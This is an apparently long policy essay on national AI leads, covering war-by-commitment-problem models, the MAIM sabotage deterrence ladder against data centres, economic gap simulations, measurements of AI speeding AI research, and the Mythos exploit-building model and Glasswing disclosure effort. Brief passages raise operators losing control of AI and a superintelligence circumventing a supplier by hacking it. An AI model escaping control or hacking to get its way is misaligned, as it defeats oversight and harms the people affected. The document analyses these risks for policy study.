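### Gas masks in 1915

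The Allies reacted to chlorine at about the same speed. When the gas came again two days after the first attack at Ypres, Canadian soldiers held wet cloths over their mouths. In May the British army issued pads soaked in chemicals that neutralise chlorine. By 6 July, 75 days after the first attack, all its troops in France had a treated flannel hood that covered the whole head.

The British took twice as long to copy Germany's chlorine weapon as to make a protective hood. A hood needed only cloth, a window and common chemicals, whereas a gas attack needed thousands of cylinders and men trained to use them. The British first released chlorine on 25 September 1915, at Loos, where the wind blew some of it back over their trenches. Germany first used phosgene, a more poisonous gas, against the British that December, but the British had expected it and had already started treating their hoods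 against it. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which masks could not fully counter because it burns the skin.

Defenders counter a threat fastest when they already understand it and can make the countermeasure from ordinary materials. Chlorine, for example, was a familiar industrial chemical, and armies had jammed radios for decades. A sudden lead in AI might produce an attack that defenders do not understand at all, which would take longer to counter. It might also produce many different attacks at once, and a defense against only one of them would be of little use.

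The leader in AI has to overcome every defence that matters, including those around nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures protecting these weapons could defeat even a superintelligence. It also cites others who think that spies would make any lead short-lived. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state might still attack in a crisis for fear of a disarming strike, even if that fear was unjustified.

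### Attacking before the lead matures

Fearon also gave the standard explanation of why a state might start such a war. War destroys things both sides want, so some deal would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot convince its rival that it will keep its promises once it has more power.

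Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would win a war over it half the time. War would do 10 worth of damage to each, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. One of them, the leader, is about to gain a capability that will raise its chance of winning to 80%. If the rival waits, it will have to accept a settlement worth about 20, reflecting its new weakness, so it does better by fighting now.

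Both would prefer a deal that gave the rival 45 and the leader 55. But once the leader has the capability it can demand 80, and nothing stops it from doing so. The rival knows this and attacks, although neither side wanted the war. In this example the rival attacks if

*expected loss of power > cost of fighting now*

The loss here is 50 − 20 = 30, which is greater than the cost of 10. If the rival thinks the capability has only a 25% chance of working, its expected loss is 7.5, so it waits. It also waits if fighting carries a 5% risk of a nuclear exchange that would cost it 500, because that risk adds 25 to the cost of fighting, for a total of 35.

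Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war, and that large, rapid shifts in power cause the problem. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can make up for each small change with a small concession. In the example, the rising state would have to hand over, in advance, something worth at least 20 that it could not take back. A government might manage that with territory, but would find it hard within weeks of an AI breakthrough.

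Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), asked why anyone would start a project that invites an attack. If the rival could see the project clearly and would certainly attack, the leader would not start it, and there would be no war. War becomes possible when the leader can hope to hide its work and the rival has to guess whether the project exists. The rival may then attack a state that has no such project. Debs and Monteiro's example is the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which found no nuclear weapons programme.

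States have often chosen to wait rather than attack, as the United States did while the Soviet Union was building its first atomic bomb. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a 1981 bombing raid and suffered little harm itself, but Iraq responded with a larger secret programme to enrich uranium.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of Scale AI at the time. The paper describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project. They named it after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate.

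A rival would start by spying on the project, then sabotage its training runs with covert cyber attacks. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. The paper recommends that states explain these steps to one another in advance, build large data centres away from cities, and allow some inspection so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake. It argues that MAIM already describes the great powers' position, because data centres are so vulnerable.

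Critics doubt that deterrence would work as well against AI development as against a missile launch. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that a rival would struggle to tell when a project had become dangerous, and that sabotage might not delay it for long. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warned that threats against data centres could lead to war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never depended on perfect information.

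The effect of MAIM also depends on how far behind the rival is. Suppose sabotage delays the leader by six months, about as long as Stuxnet probably delayed Iran. A rival three months behind would then be three months ahead, and the former leader would have a strong reason to sabotage it in return. A rival two years behind would gain much less from the same attack, though it might fear the leader more.

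### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the danger of attack is a reason not to race to superintelligence at all. People who want the United States to race generally assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival would know that the system could disarm it and threaten its survival, so it might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the system was ready.

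They see three ways for the leader to avoid this. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. The leader might keep the project secret, but they think this is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves, in which case the leader cannot count on winning.

By most of the estimates above, the real contest at the end of 2026 looks like the last of these cases. A government whose companies are a few months behind has some reason to keep racing instead of attacking. Imitation makes an attack less likely, because a rival that expects to catch up soon expects to lose less by waiting. An attack would become more likely again if AI began to speed up its own development and the rival concluded that it would never catch up.

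Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, meaning each side would rather hold back if it can be sure the other is holding back too. Reliable inspection could then be enough to stop the race, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side prefers to race whatever the other does. They think winning would be dangerous because the winner could lose control of its system or become a dictatorship. The argument depends on how much a government fears these outcomes, since someone who expects a superintelligence to obey its makers, and trusts those makers, would not prefer to hold back.

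### Could a rival see or stop a secret lead?

How easily rivals can detect a lead depends on what produced it. A project that needs new data centres and power stations is visible from space. A better training method that runs on existing chips gives satellites nothing new to photograph, and companies already have private models that outsiders cannot measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Insiders can still reveal a hidden project. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and kept its purpose from nearly all of them, but Soviet spies followed its progress.

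A rival would find it harder to stop a lead than to detect one. Bombing a data centre would slow the leader's research and leave it with fewer chips to run the model on, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere. An attack would work best before the leader had a finished model to copy, but that is also when the rival would have the least evidence that it needed to attack.

### Whether to press early

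Axelrod and Iliev's model can show how these threats affect the leader's timing. The table keeps their die roll and discount and varies only persistence (*P*), which applies to an unused capability, and stealth (*S*), which applies to one that its owner has used. The values are illustrative.

| Threat to the lead | *P* | *S* | Lowest stakes worth acting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the risk from using it | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
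| Rivals copy it half the time, whether or not the owner uses it | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Using it prompts a countermeasure | 1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Rivals attack it half the time if the owner waits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Imitation gives the leader a reason to hurry, since the lead will disappear anyway. If rivals will start on countermeasures only after the capability is first used, the leader has a reason to wait for an important occasion and to have reserves ready when it comes. Haig's critics made this argument about the tank. But if defenders are already working on an answer, waiting gives them time to finish it, and the leader again has a reason to hurry.

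Fear of attack creates the strongest pressure to act, because a leader that waits may lose everything. But the model does not include retaliation, and a leader that presses its advantage against a nuclear-armed rival may provoke the attack it was trying to avoid.

Measures against one threat can make another worse. If a government keeps its best model secret, the model is harder to distill, but rivals have more reason to fear what it can do and attack. If the government lets everyone use the model, rivals may catch up within months, but they will also have less to gain from starting a war.

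## When a lead compounds and when it fades

Rivals can end a lead through copying, countermeasures or sabotage, but a lead can also grow. A country with better AI may earn more, spend the money on chips, and use the chips to improve its AI further. Its lead will last only if this feedback works faster than rivals can catch up. The RAND study by Sytsma models both effects with a set of equations.

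### The gaps between two economies

The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a group of allies. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of labour, human or artificial. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader uses AI. The hardware gap, Δh, covers chips, data centres and electricity. The income gap, Δy, follows from the other three.

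All the gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change as follows:

*yearly change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × min(Δz, Δh)*

*yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)*

*yearly change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh*

*Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)*

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
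|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if copying erodes it, positive if better AI widens it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Erosion of the deployment gap as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Erosion of the hardware gap as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
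| β | How much wider use of AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |

Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings. If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, Δκ grows to match, and the income gap is Δx + Δz. The leader can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run, so the first equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. When hardware is the limit, Δh also replaces Δz in the income equation.

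### Two ways to pull ahead without an intelligence explosion

In this model, an intelligence explosion means that λx is positive, so a technology gap widens on its own. A lead can still grow when λx is negative and copying keeps eroding the leader's technological advantage.

Suppose hardware is plentiful. Wider use improves the leader's technology at the rate β, while copying erodes the technology gap at the rate λx. A deployment gap of 1 can therefore sustain a technology gap of β/λx, ignoring the minus sign. By the same reasoning, a technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/λz. Going once round the loop multiplies the original gap by βρ/λxλz. If the result is greater than 1, the lead grows, which gives the condition

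*βρ > λxλz*

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, better technology can't widen the use of AI, because there is nothing to run it on, and ρ drops out. The loop then runs through money. Better technology raises income, income buys hardware, and running more AI improves the technology. The lead grows if

*βμ > λx(λh + μ)*

The right side includes μ because hardware also earns income, some of which buys more hardware. The hardware gap therefore shrinks more slowly than it would under λh alone.

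One of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "stable gap", has λx, λz and λh all at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With fast investment, the two tests give opposite answers:

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |
| Erosion | 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 | 0.15 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.015 |
| Result | The lead grows | The lead fades |
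| Long-run change in the gaps | +13% a year | −2% a year |

A lead that shrinks by 2% a year takes about 30 years to halve, so the follower would notice little improvement for a long time. This is why it is called a "stable gap", even though the lead is shrinking.

The growing lead is also vulnerable to a hardware shortage. With these numbers, the deployment gap grows to more than three times the hardware gap, so hardware soon becomes scarce and the second test applies. To stay in the first column, the leader needs more hardware than its extra income buys. It could also hold back the follower's hardware, since in the model, hardware is scarce only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. Export controls on chips could therefore help a lead grow even if they added no chips to the leader's own stock.

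When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not change whether the lead grows.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with random values from the ranges in the table. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months before fading, and each simulation covered 20 years.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
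| The lead grows, but income stays below 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

Two economies that began as equals would reach a hundredfold gap only if the leader grew about 26 percentage points faster every year for 20 years. In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years. Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage covers both groups, but a government would hardly regard a 30% lead as dominance.

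A longer head start made large gaps more common but barely changed whether leads grew or faded. With fast investment, 46% of simulations with a three-month head start reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 62% of those with a 24-month head start. The share of leads that faded stayed near 20% throughout.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel. In Sytsma's shorter essay, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about ten years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases took about three years.

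### Why half the simulations does not mean a 50% chance

Sytsma drew λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50. Technology gaps widen themselves when λx is above zero, which is 62.5% of that range, so Sytsma built widening gaps into most of the simulations. The results therefore do not show that a leader has an even chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival.

One can undo this choice roughly. About 2,500 of the 4,000 draws should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 did, which is 5.5%. The overall share then depends on how likely one thinks it is that λx is positive:

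| Assumed chance that technology gaps widen themselves | Share reaching a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's draws) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

Even these figures depend on the other ranges. Sytsma let β and ρ vary from 0 to 1 because there is no historical evidence about them. He says the results describe how the system behaves rather than forecast it.

The top of the range for λx is also doubtful. It starts from an estimate that automated research would make AI software progress three to six times faster. Sytsma assumes that half of this progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gives about 0.5. But this result is the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the gap is 1, meaning the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.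 A λx of 0.5 makes the leader pull away more slowly than the estimate implies when the gap is smaller than 1, and faster when it is larger.

### A follower that acts late

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader's income reached five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains to slow both its research and its use of AI. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, purchasing rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

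| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

The policies do poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because their effects on λx are too small. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, so a leader with a λx of 0.25 would still have 0.19 and would keep pulling away. Containment does not change λx at all. A policy that stopped the leader's research would do better, but it might amount to bombing data centres.

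Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the intelligence-explosion cases, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if it began early enough. It fits the other cases less well, because at the same fivefold gap, strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial, and starting it somewhat earlier made little difference.

It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could deny the leader anything. The follower would need to control something the leader could not quickly replace, as China did with rare earths.

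### Labour, reliability and larger gaps

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task, and that one unit of deployed AI does the work of one to 16 people. The upper figure is for AI that works around the clock, about 4.2 times a 40-hour week, and is roughly four times as efficient as a person. If some tasks still need people, adding more AI helps less, because those people limit how much gets done.

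Sytsma adds this limit to the model and finds that a lead can still grow, but the feedback through deployment is weaker as long as humans remain important. In the "stable gap" example with plentiful hardware, feedback was about 3.6 times as strong as erosion. If each 10% increase in deployed AI raised the effective workforce by only 2%, and the feedback weakened in proportion, the lead would fade.

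The model also assumes that AI systems do what their operators want and that the leader can deploy them reliably, which armed forces and companies have often failed to do. A leader that has to check its systems carefully, or withdraw them after a failure, would have a lower ρ than its technology alone would give it. If operators lost control of the AI, the comparison of national incomes would be irrelevant.

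Another simplification in the model favours the leader by keeping the rates of erosion the same however large the gap becomes, even though a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would stop growing at some very large but finite size. The model also leaves out war and other countries' alliances.

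### Davidson on outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson reaches a similar question from the theory of economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But AI and robots could turn output into more workers, who would produce more output and then more workers. Growth might then speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

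*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

where *Y₀* is the size of the economy at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the strength of the feedback. Suppose one economy starts at 60 and another at 40, with *k* at 0.001. They begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. After ten years they have reached 150 and 67, and after 15 years 600 and 100, so the larger one's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. The equation gives infinite output before year 17, so something would have to slow the growth before then.

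One objection is that trade could let the rest of the world outgrow the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. Davidson accepts that the leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already have that much, and a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would take the United States alone to about 70% of world output.

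No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, cannot produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. But Davidson thinks a leader might accept a large temporary fall in output, or decouple gradually, if the reward were permanent economic dominance.

He finds the spread of technology much harder to answer. American companies would want to sell their AI to German manufacturers, which have the factories and skilled workers to use it. Many of the new robots would then be in Germany, where engineers could take them apart. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Such an effort is most likely to come from a bloc of allies trying to outgrow its authoritarian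 rivals, or from a small group that had seized power.

A leader that succeeded could then consolidate its lead by claiming resources in space. Far more energy is available there, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. The leader would keep its larger share of the solar system's resources even after technology eventually stopped improving and other countries could copy its machines. This assumes other countries would let it take so much, and Davidson sets military responses aside.

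Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would start with, say, $1 trillion of factories and robots, against about $400 trillion of productive capital elsewhere. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected capital to double in about a year just after AGI, which would give the company less than $2 trillion after the same nine months. He later judged its chances to be better, because it might first improve its AI far beyond AGI.

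### Kokotajlo on hoarding and copying

Kokotajlo's case for dominance through gradual progress depends on secrecy. The leading project can use every public discovery while keeping its own secret, so it has more ideas than any rival, even if the rest of the world produces more in total. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a few AI projects can keep secrets better than a whole economy. His later correction about leads measured in time makes secrecy essential to the argument.

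He also considered the objection that the followers would pool their research. He replied that AI research depends on a few talented people working closely together, which a coalition would find harder to organise than trade. A coalition that managed it would be a single project that might become dominant.

Kokotajlo disputed Davidson's view of copying in the comments on the LessWrong version of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. Suppose AI makes the leader's progress 100 times faster, but human engineers elsewhere still need six months to take a product apart and reproduce it. By then the leader has made what would have been 50 years of progress at the old rate, and the copy is obsolete. Replacing human researchers with AI would also leave spies with fewer people to recruit.

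Davidson replied that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because copying starts with more clues. Kokotajlo then agreed that copying would speed up almost as much as inventing if other countries had equally good AI, and Davidson agreed that in a very fast intelligence explosion, AI six months behind might be too weak to help.

Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about factories. If industrial capital doubles once a year, the leader's stock grows by 41% during a six-month lead, and the followers have time to get good AI and catch up. If it doubles every month, the leader's stock grows 64-fold in the same six months. Davidson added that firms such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait to deal with the second-placed country. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence would find ways around such a firm, like buying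 it, hacking it or hiring away its staff.

Evidence from 2026 supports Kokotajlo's claims about secrecy, but not yet his claims about its effects. Companies keep important models and methods to themselves, yet the best downloadable models are still only months behind. If AI research moved at 100 times its normal speed, a four-month lag would equal 33 years of ordinary progress, but it is nowhere near that fast.

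### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies mainly on an index that combines many test results. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

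*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), describes this acceleration as a rise from about 15 points a year to about 29. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard the test questions are assumed to be. The acceleration therefore looks real, but its size is uncertain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. That would mean AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders cannot fully check this reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts by saying the details might help others go faster. In his statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that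 AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Amdahl's law can reconcile this with an overall speed-up of 1.7 if AI made 45% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. The employees may also have overestimated their productivity, but either way the remaining 55% of the work would now limit progress.

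According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AISI told the prime minister in a letter on 30 November that Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model entirely by itself. AISI also said that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

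None of this measures λx directly, because a leader gains no time on a rival that speeds up just as much. A rival three months behind trails by a little under four points when both improve at 15 points a year, and by a little over seven at 29, but in either case it needs three months to reach the leader's current level. The leader therefore has no more time to field its models than before, although each month of its lead is a larger gap in points.

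### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would also require the speed-up to keep growing. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed much of the bottleneck analysis.

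The AI Futures Project's forecasters, including Kokotajlo, changed their minds quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had barely moved. In November, after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

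Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, and they have not established why it was wrong. That underestimate is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it also makes the model a weak guide to the exact month.

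Others who accept METR's findings draw weaker conclusions from them. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Someone who saw only public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. A rival government might therefore underestimate both the leader's speed and its own need to respond.

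The researcher Ege Erdil has long doubted that automating AI research would by itself cause an intelligence explosion, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If he is right, the slower routes in Sytsma's model matter more, and followers have more time to copy technology and build hardware.

The 2026 evidence counts somewhat against Erdil, since AI is probably the main reason that one leading company's pace has almost doubled, and it does most of the work in a growing share of that company's research tasks. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that one country would keep the benefit. Lifland and colleagues themselves think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. China could then use the same AI to speed up its own research, and the leader's advantage would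 depend mainly on how many more chips it had for running the AI.

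## The Mythos cyber capability in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best-documented case so far of a sudden AI advantage. It was far better than the company's earlier models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic used it mainly to help repair software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks for the United States, reportedly used it for attack. Other parts of the US government were in a dispute with Anthropic and cut off access to its newest models for almost three weeks.

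### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview's hacking ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic did not train the model specifically to hack. In one test, the researchers, who work for Anthropic, compared it with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, using flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training could ask the model for an attack in the evening and have one by morning.

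Outside evidence confirms the jump but suggests it was smaller. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also released in April, was about three months ahead. By this measure, Anthropic led its closest rival by roughly four months of normal progress. The two intervals overlap, so the lead could have been much smaller.

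It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 large organisations published 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 level, and in May they published 262% more. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people were searching much harder. The security company AISLE says even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than discovering it in a large program.

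The lead was therefore clearest in attack. Defenders also benefited, because a model that can build a working attack can prove that a flaw is real, which reduces false alarms.

### Anthropic's choice of defence first

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and created *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The company expected others to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix as much software as possible before then.

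Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it random input. Fuzzers are now a standard tool of defence, though people once feared they would mainly help attackers. But they warn that attackers could gain more during the transition if AI companies release their models carelessly.

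Access to Mythos widened in steps. The White House at first rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials thought Anthropic was short of computing power and feared that more users would limit the government's own access. By early June, however, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

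On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that passed dangerous requests to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without those filters, for approved users. In August, Anthropic also began to offer Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an arrangement in which customers can have the model scan their code and receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask it for an attack.

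Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, again alongside a Fable version with safeguards. Any organisation in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Seven months earlier, only about 50 organisations had access to a weaker model.

### Why repairs fell behind discoveries

Outsiders can closely follow only one part of Glasswing, Anthropic's own search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The May figures below come from *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), an update on the programme, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November figures come from the same public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

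| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Repaired, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 532 flaws between these dates, or about 97 a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the other 4,458 that Anthropic had reported by November, even if it reported no more.

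VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, reports in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that only 217 flaws were marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

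Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* why one count of repaired flaws is 217 and another is 629. VulnCheck's count of 217 is based on the ledger's status labels. The count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The second count is the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, about seven in eight reported flaws remain open.

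VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic sent some maintainers the same flaw more than once, which wasted their time.

Discovery is easy to speed up because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Repair involves more people:

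1. A security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks that nobody has already fixed it.
2. The firm writes a report for the program's maintainers, who are often volunteers.
3. The maintainers decide whether they agree, write a repair and test that it breaks nothing else.
4. They release a new version.
5. Everyone who uses the program installs it.

By November, the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed that 94% of those reviewed were real. But they had reported only 1,862 to maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and others were waiting because nobody had time to report them. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 that the firms had not reviewed. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, so there would not have been enough time to repair thousands.

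Repairs went much faster when the organisation looking for flaws also owned the code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks. Open-source maintainers working from Anthropic's reports repaired fewer than a third as many in seven months. The companies had paid staff and could release a repair without anyone else's approval. By May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own products. The public ledger omits flaws the partners fixed privately, so it probably greatly understates the programme's results.

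In October, Anthropic tried to avoid the queue at the security firms. It launched a scanner that maintainers could request for their own projects, and said it had already sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all of them. This moved the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor flaws and nine needed more work. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only in public, because Stenberg's team was getting too many reports from all sources.

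Curl is a hard test because other AI tools had already searched its code. But Cornelißen cites a wider comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In April, Anthropic's contractors had given exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Maintainers may know better which parts of a program an attacker can reach. If nearly every report is marked urgent, maintainers can't use the ratings to decide which flaws to repair first.

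### The NSA's reported use

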